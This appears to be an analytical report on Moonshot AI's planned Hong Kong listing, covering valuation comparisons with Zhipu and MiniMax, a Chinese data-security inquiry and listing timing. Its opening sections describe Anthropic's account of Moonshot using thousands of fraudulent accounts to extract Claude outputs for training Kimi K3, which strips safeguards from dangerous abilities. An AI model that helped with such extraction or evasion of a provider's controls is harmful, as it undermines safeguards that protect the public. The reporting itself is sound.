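Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded customer requests in one ten-day period. They came through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

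Moonshot's 23 million exchanges average about 250,000 a day, and the forwarded requests in that period about 30,000 a day. Secretly answering customers with Claude may therefore have accounted for a fairly small share of the exchanges, although Anthropic gives the number of forwarded requests for only one period. The totals also do not show how much Claude's answers improved Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, so some of the exchanges came too late to help train it. Anthropic says its own research found a significant improvement from fewer exchanges than these labs harvested, but it does not measure the effect on K3.

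Anthropic competes with Moonshot and has a commercial interest in the dispute. Only Anthropic can see Claude's full records, so outsiders cannot easily check its count. However, it attributes the campaign to Moonshot with high confidence and gives details that Moonshot could contest, such as dates, techniques and the content of particular requests.

American law enforcement and intelligence agencies made the same charge as Anthropic on 8 September, accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting information from American models on a large scale. *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among the targets. The agencies thought that the Chinese government might have known about the practice, and that it could strengthen China's military and its ability to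 carry out cyberattacks.

Moonshot appears not to have answered these accusations in public. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied to the American agencies the next day. She credited China's progress in AI to its own research and to open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations, but did not address Moonshot's conduct.

Anthropic argues that a model trained in this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from the original without gaining the safeguards that limit their use. This concern is greater for a model like K3, because anyone can download its weights and Moonshot cannot withdraw them.

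The accusations would not by themselves stop a Hong Kong listing. Zhipu listed there while it was on the US export blacklist. But the accusations could make Moonshot's business harder to run if the US government put it on the same list or if American cloud companies became unwilling to host K3. Google would be in an especially odd position, because the American agencies named its models among those they said Chinese companies had copied. Two of the banks working on the IPO, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, are also American.

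Share prices give little indication of how investors might react. Anthropic's September report also named Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares fell on 11 September, the day after it came out. But Alibaba's shares rose that day, even though Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to the company.

### The Chinese data security inquiry

Anthropic's report also caused Moonshot a problem in China. If Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, it sent their data to an American company. The report gives two examples. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably connected with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse footage of a person in Chengdu from hundreds of surveillance cameras, some of them outside military sites. Another, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, revealed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese firms.

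DeepSeek faces the same accusation. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to it over 14 days in July. Anthropic says some of them exposed a Chinese technology company's plans for an important AI programme and material from engineers building a police case-management system.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The CAC summoned all seven Chinese developers that Anthropic named, including Zhipu and MiniMax. It soon focused on Moonshot and DeepSeek because of the examples in the report, according to Stan (2026), *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*.

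Sputnik reported that officials visited the two companies' offices and questioned managers and staff to find out how serious any leak was. The officials were worried that military, police and corporate data had become visible to the United States, and that the companies had broken Chinese data security rules. They seem to have been much less interested in the companies' use of Claude for training. Alibaba, which ran by far the largest campaign in Anthropic's account, was not the focus of the inquiry.

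When Stan wrote on 22 September, the CAC had not decided on a penalty and neither company had commented publicly. Rahmoune (2026) reports in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other Chinese AI companies began auditing themselves. The inquiry is some evidence that Chinese officials found Anthropic's examples plausible, but it does not establish that Moonshot leaked anything.

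### How the inquiry could delay the listing

The CSRC can consult other government departments before completing Moonshot's filing, and that time does not count towards its deadline. The CSRC could therefore leave the application open until the CAC has finished, without refusing it. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026) noted in July that the regulator's approval matters most for companies in strategic sectors, and Moonshot is in one.

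The CAC also licenses AI services, controls the transfer of data abroad and can order a company to withdraw a product, all without going to court. A fine would be a one-off cost for a company that has raised more than $5.5 billion. An order to suspend Kimi in China, even for a few months, would do more damage because it would interrupt the growth on which the $50 billion valuation is based.

Regulators have a reason to settle the matter before the IPO. In 2021 the CAC opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York, and then ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app. Investors who had just bought the shares lost heavily. An inquiry that delays Moonshot's listing would harm the public much less than one that begins after trading starts.

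Even a short inquiry could delay Moonshot's listing by longer than the inquiry lasts, because Hong Kong normally requires the accounts in a prospectus to be no more than six months old. With accounts to the end of September 2026, Moonshot could issue a prospectus until the end of March 2027. If it missed that date, it would need audited figures for a later period, and the exchange would have to review them.

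Moonshot's prospectus will also have to address whether the company forwarded requests to Claude, a question it has so far avoided. Moonshot's directors are legally responsible for the prospectus's contents, and its sponsors must check the facts. If Moonshot denies forwarding requests, Anthropic may publish more of its records. An admission would support both the American accusations and the Chinese inquiry, and would raise the question of how many customers paid for Kimi and received answers from Claude.

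The inquiry probably didn't delay the listing from 2026 to early 2027. The Financial Times' sources already thought in early August that Moonshot might have to wait until 2027, and DoNews gave the first quarter as the earliest date on 10 September, the day Anthropic's report appeared. In October, two weeks after the inquiry became public, Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026) still reported a target of early 2027. The people close to the deal evidently thought the date was achievable, though Kitson warned that the inquiry could change the timetable and the amount raised.

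Moonshot appears not to have published a prospectus by early December, and the CAC appears not to have announced a result. Since the application is confidential, the lack of a prospectus is little indication of its progress. Zhipu began trading nine days after opening its public offer, so Moonshot could stay silent well into the new year and still list by the end of March.

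## What the earlier listings mean for the price and timing of Moonshot's offering

Private investors valued Moonshot at about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026. On 7 December, the stock market valued Zhipu at about $20 billion and MiniMax at about $8 billion. At those two companies' ratios of market value to revenue, Moonshot would be worth between $8 billion and $18 billion, based on its revenue in the middle of the year. That range is probably too low, because Moonshot has almost certainly grown since then. But even at the higher ratio, its revenue would have to have almost tripled since mid-year to justify $50 billion.

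### How banks price a company from its listed rivals

A company that has never traded has no market price, so its banks start from similar companies that do. They usually work like this:

1. They choose a measure that all the companies share. Loss-making developers have no profits to compare, so the banks use revenue.
2. They divide each listed company's market value by its revenue.
3. They multiply the new company's revenue by that ratio.
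4. They take off a discount, often 10% to 15%, to attract buyers to a share with no trading record.

MiniMax was worth about $7.8 billion on 7 December. Doubling its revenue for the first half of 2026 gives an estimate of $233 million for the full year, so the company was valued at about 34 times its annual revenue. At that multiple, a rival with $248 million of revenue would be worth about $8.3 billion, or $7.1 billion after a 15% discount.

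The answer depends heavily on which day's share price is used. MiniMax's shares closed at HK$87.40 on 25 November, their lowest since the listing and 47% below the offer price, according to 证券时报. Eight trading days later they had doubled. At the 25 November price, the same rival would have been worth $4.2 billion before the discount.

The estimate also depends on which rival is used, because Zhipu's ratio on 7 December was 72, more than twice MiniMax's. *Valuing IPOs* (Kim and Ritter, 1999) tested the method on American offerings from the early 1990s and found that it predicted prices only modestly well, because young companies in the same industry trade at very different ratios. Earnings forecasts worked better than past earnings, so Moonshot's banks will probably rely on forecasts.

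Banks often also subtract a company's cash to value the business alone. Zhipu had about HK$4.6 billion in cash at the end of June and raised another HK$31.4 billion in July. If it still had all of that money in December, investors were paying about 56 times revenue for the business, not counting its debts.

### Why recurring and reported revenue don't mix

*Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Moonshot's annual recurring revenue as $300 million in June and its valuation as more than $30 billion. Moonshot was worth 100 times that revenue at $30 billion and 167 times at $50 billion. The $300 million figure is still the latest reported.

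Those ratios aren't directly comparable with Zhipu's 72, because they use recurring revenue and Zhipu's uses revenue from its accounts. For a company that is growing fast, recurring revenue is much larger than reported revenue, so using it makes the shares look much cheaper. In March, MiniMax's market value of about $45 billion was 300 times its recurring revenue of $150 million, but 570 times its 2025 revenue of $79 million. Auditors don't check recurring revenue, and each company can define it differently.

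A fairer comparison uses the roughly $62 million that Moonshot probably took in during the second quarter, or $248 million a year, which puts the $50 billion valuation at about 200 times revenue. This still favors Moonshot slightly, because it leaves out the first quarter, which was presumably weaker, while the other two companies' figures include it.

The table uses exchange rates of 7.8 Hong Kong dollars and 6.77 renminbi to the US dollar. MiniMax's value for 8 July is estimated from its 18% fall the next day.

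| Company and date | Value | Annual revenue used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, July | $30 billion | $300 million, recurring, June | 100 |
| Moonshot, autumn | $50 billion | $300 million, recurring, June | 167 |
| Moonshot, autumn | $50 billion | $248 million, second quarter times four | 202 |
| Zhipu, 8 July | $104 billion | $282 million, first half doubled | 370 |
| Zhipu, 20 October | $30 billion | $282 million, first half doubled | 106 |
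| Zhipu, 7 December | $20 billion | $282 million, first half doubled | 72 |
| MiniMax, 8 July | $15 billion | $233 million, first half doubled | 63 |
| MiniMax, 25 November | $4 billion | $233 million, first half doubled | 17 |
| MiniMax, 7 December | $8 billion | $233 million, first half doubled | 34 |

In July, Moonshot could argue that a $50 billion valuation was low compared with Zhipu's. It had that figure in mind by 22 July, before it had begun talks with investors, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). By December, Zhipu's ratio had fallen by four-fifths, which made $50 billion look very high by the same comparison.

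### Is Moonshot worth more than Zhipu?

Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, had 465.6 million shares after its July sale and has not split them since. Its share price fell below HK$500 on 20 October, and at HK$500 the company was worth about HK$233 billion ($30 billion). That was 40% less than the valuation investors had just agreed for Moonshot, and Zhipu has lost another third of its value since.

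The companies ranked differently by value when those investors were negotiating. In early September, Zhipu had a market value of $66 billion and DeepSeek a private valuation of about $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot's investors valued it at about three-quarters of Zhipu's market value. At the same ratio to Zhipu's December value, Moonshot would be worth about $15 billion.

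Moonshot's size doesn't explain the gap. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $141 million. Moonshot's was probably below $124 million, the total if its first quarter had matched its second.

Moonshot also looks more expensive than Zhipu on forecasts for the end of the year. It reportedly expected recurring revenue of $1 billion by then, so a $50 billion valuation would be 50 times that revenue. Brokerage analysts at Dolphin Research gave $1.73 billion as an optimistic figure for Zhipu, which would put the company's December value at about 12 times its recurring revenue. At that ratio, Moonshot would be worth about $12 billion. Both forecasts could prove far too high, but the two ratios would match only if Zhipu fell short of its forecast by much more than Moonshot did.

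### Reasons to pay more, and reasons not to

Growth is the best argument for a higher price. Moonshot's recurring revenue rose by half in the two months before it released Kimi K3, and demand for K3 then exceeded its available computing capacity. At Zhipu's December ratio, a $50 billion valuation requires about $700 million of annual revenue, and Moonshot would be well past that if it met its forecast. But Zhipu's ratio uses revenue from the first half of the year. If Zhipu has also grown quickly since June, its true ratio is lower, and Moonshot would need more than $700 million to justify the same valuation.

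Investors could also believe that Moonshot has the better model. ChinaTechNews reported that K3's release sent technology shares down around the world. MiniMax's recovery after it released M4 shows how quickly investors will pay more for a company with a strong new model. Moonshot therefore has good reason to release one shortly before it sells shares. The revenue-sharing deals it has discussed with American cloud companies might also bring in money without large spending on chips.

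That kind of lead may not last until March. 证券时报 reported tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which MiniMax's M4, running on a Huawei chip, produced three times as many tokens per chip as Kimi K3.1 running on Nvidia's GB300, at the same speed for each user. The Huawei chip has about 13% of the GB300's computing power. If that advantage holds in ordinary use, MiniMax can cut its prices further than Moonshot can, at least until Moonshot redesigns its own models. MiniMax also plans to release M4's weights within weeks.

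The newspaper attributed MiniMax's long decline to the end of the lock-ups, larger losses, fiercer competition and pressure on its supply of computing. Moonshot certainly faces the last two. It also has to explain the Chinese data inquiry and Anthropic's accusations, which neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had to deal with when they sold their shares in January.

Nobody outside Moonshot can settle the argument yet, because the company hasn't published the figures that China Money Network expected public investors to examine, which are recognised revenue, gross margin, customer retention and infrastructure spending. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, may matter most. In the first half of the year it was 26% at Zhipu and 18% at MiniMax. If Moonshot's were 50%, a much higher ratio of value to revenue would be reasonable.

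A high offer price would not prove that investors had valued Moonshot correctly. Purnanandam and Swaminathan, in *Are IPOs Really Underpriced?* (2004), compared more than 2,000 American IPOs with similar listed companies and found that the typical offer price was 14% to 50% too high by that standard. The most overpriced shares rose most on the first day but did worse over the next five years. Moonshot's shares could therefore sell at a large premium to Zhipu's, rise sharply when trading begins, and still be a poor investment.

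### Competition for investors' money

Moonshot would be selling into a crowded market. Since July, any company can apply confidentially to list in Hong Kong, so it has become harder to judge how many are waiting. Moonshot's banks may not learn of a large rival offering until a few weeks before it opens.

Moonshot's offering will compete most directly with new shares from other AI labs. Zhipu's July sale barred it from issuing more shares for 60 days, but that restriction ended in September. Its directors can still issue 69.4 million shares without another vote. At the December price, those shares would be worth about $3 billion, roughly the smaller of the two amounts Moonshot reportedly wants to raise. Zhipu still plans to sell shares in Shanghai, and DeepSeek may list there in 2027.

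Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) put DeepSeek's latest funding round, led by Tencent and CATL, at RMB 80 billion to 100 billion ($12 billion to $15 billion). Tencent is also an investor in Moonshot.

The Zhipu shares that become tradable in January 2027 are worth about $7.8 billion at the December price, more than Moonshot's offering even if it raises $5 billion. In July, shares worth $11.5 billion became tradable at the start of a record run of lock-up expiries in Hong Kong, while some companies were also preparing to sell new shares, according to *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026).

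A share price can fall sharply before early investors are free to sell, or within hours on the day itself. Zhipu and MiniMax lost nearly half their value in two weeks as their July dates approached, according to 财新网's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026). On 9 July, the first day MiniMax's early investors could sell, its shares were up 3.75% at around midday, according to 财联社's *MINIMAX解禁首日港股AI双雄仍延续强势 智谱一度涨超20%* (2026), but they closed 18% down.

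Moonshot would do better to set its price after Zhipu's early shareholders become free to sell in January than just before. It would then know whether they were selling heavily before it committed to a price, and a large worry would be gone if most of them kept their shares.

Mainland investors are another source of demand, but they will probably come too late to help with the offering. They bought a net HK$596 million of MiniMax shares through Stock Connect over three days in mid-November, while the price fell 21%. Zhipu joined Stock Connect five months after listing and MiniMax after seven, so Moonshot could not expect those buyers before the second half of 2027.

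Offerings in other countries also compete for investors' money. SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic later in the year. Anthropic's shares closed at a record high at the start of December, according to 每日经济新闻, days after MiniMax's hit a record low. Investors evidently still want to own AI developers, which helps Moonshot if they see it as a cheaper alternative to Anthropic but hurts it if they would rather own Anthropic itself.

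### What earlier IPOs can predict

Zhipu's shares rose 13% on their first day and MiniMax's rose 109%. For decades, economists have studied how first-day gains like these affect the companies that list next.

Lowry and Schwert's *IPO Market Cycles* (2002) examined American IPOs from 1960 to 1997 and found that more companies go public after a period of large first-day gains, which fits the rush to list in 2026. News that reached investors between a company's application and the sale of its shares helped predict its first-day gain, but the size of recent first-day gains when it applied did not.

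Most of the news from the earlier listings has been bad for Moonshot. Zhipu was worth about $66 billion when Moonshot reportedly applied, and has lost about 70% of its value since. Kitson wrote that Moonshot might begin sounding out investors in October. Any prices investors mentioned early that month are already out of date, because Zhipu's shares have fallen by nearly half since 9 October.

Banks also tend to adjust an offer price only partly in response to new information, as Hanley showed for American offerings in *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993). Shares priced above their published range rose strongly on the first day, while those priced below it barely rose. If weak demand forces Moonshot to price its shares at the bottom of its range or lower, the low price alone would not be a reason to expect a first-day rise like MiniMax's.

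These studies cover American companies, most of them far smaller than Moonshot. In Hong Kong, cornerstone investors commit their money before the offer opens, and they can look at how the earlier listings turned out. At the December prices, cornerstone investors who had kept their shares since January had nearly tripled their money on Zhipu and made about 5% on MiniMax. Investors who bought in the July share sales and kept their shares had lost money on both companies, so cornerstone investors in Moonshot will probably ask for a larger discount than those who bought in January.

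### List soon, wait or add Shanghai

A lower valuation means that Moonshot must sell more of itself to raise the same amount.

| Valuation before the new money | Stake sold to raise $3 billion | Stake sold to raise $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| $30 billion | 9.1% | 14.3% |
| $20 billion | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| $12 billion | 20.0% | 29.4% |

The main reason for Moonshot to list by March is its shortage of computing power, which forced it to turn away subscribers in July. It may lose customers it can't serve to a rival for good. K3 will also look less impressive every month. If DeepSeek lists first, Moonshot will benefit less from the scarcity of listed Chinese AI labs that helped Zhipu and MiniMax in the spring.

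Moonshot could limit its losses from a low price by selling fewer shares at first, as Zhipu did in January. But Zhipu's second sale raised so much only because its share price had risen, and Moonshot can't count on that. Moonshot would also normally have to wait six months after listing to issue more shares, so if it raised too little in a March listing, it couldn't sell more until September.

Waiting would give the internet regulator time to finish its inquiry and Moonshot time to produce audited accounts for all of 2026, including nearly six months of income from K3. The market might also recover, though it could just as easily get worse.

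Moonshot applied confidentially, so it can postpone its offering without announcing anything. A Hong Kong application normally lapses after six months, so one filed on 2 September would need renewing in early March, which is routine. *Second Time Lucky?* (Dunbar and Foerster, 2008) found that only about 9% of American companies that withdrew an IPO later completed one, but that figure is a poor guide to Moonshot's chances because many of those companies had publicly failed to find buyers.

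The choice depends mostly on how long Moonshot's cash will last. It had raised more than $5.5 billion by early September. Zhipu, by comparison, spent about $315 million on research in the first half of the year. Even if Moonshot spends at three times that rate, it could probably wait comfortably until the second half of 2027, so selling a fifth of the company for $5 billion in March looks like a bad deal. But if Moonshot has promised most of its cash to computing suppliers, it may have to accept the price on offer.

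Judging by Zhipu's slow progress in Shanghai, adding a listing there would not solve the problem in time. It could still be useful later if mainland investors pay more for the shares than Hong Kong investors do. A small Hong Kong offering followed by a larger one in Shanghai would let Moonshot sell most of its shares at the higher price, if the difference lasts that long.

### What a low price would mean for late investors

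If Moonshot listed at a valuation of $20 billion, not counting the money raised in the offering, investors who bought at a $50 billion valuation would have lost at least 60% on paper. Those who bought in July, at a post-money valuation of $35 billion, would have lost at least 43%. Investors from the company's first years would probably still have a large profit, so early and recent investors could disagree about whether to go ahead with the listing.

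Late investors often have contracts that protect them. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) examined the legal filings of 135 American private companies worth over $1 billion. At 24% of them, recent investors could veto an IPO at a lower price than they had paid, and at 15% they had a guaranteed return if the company went public. The company usually honors such a guarantee by giving the investor extra shares. An investor who had paid $100 million at the $50 billion valuation would need two and a half times as many shares to break even at $20 billion, diluting the other shareholders.

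Such terms also make the headline valuation misleading, because it prices all shares as though they carried the newest investors' protection, and most don't. Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that the reported valuations were on average 48% higher than the companies were worth. If Moonshot's $50 billion valuation were too high by the same proportion, the company would be worth about $34 billion, still well above what the comparison with Zhipu supports.

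Moonshot has not published its investors' terms. The Hong Kong exchange generally forbids arrangements that tie an earlier investor's price to the IPO price, so the shareholders would have to remove or settle any such guarantee before the listing. Late investors with a veto could use it to demand compensation or a delay.

Moonshot's existing shareholders may well prefer a delay. If the company completes its move to the mainland, they can't sell for a year after the listing, whatever happens to the price. Investors who bought Zhipu's new shares in July could sell them immediately, and those who kept them had lost 79% by December.
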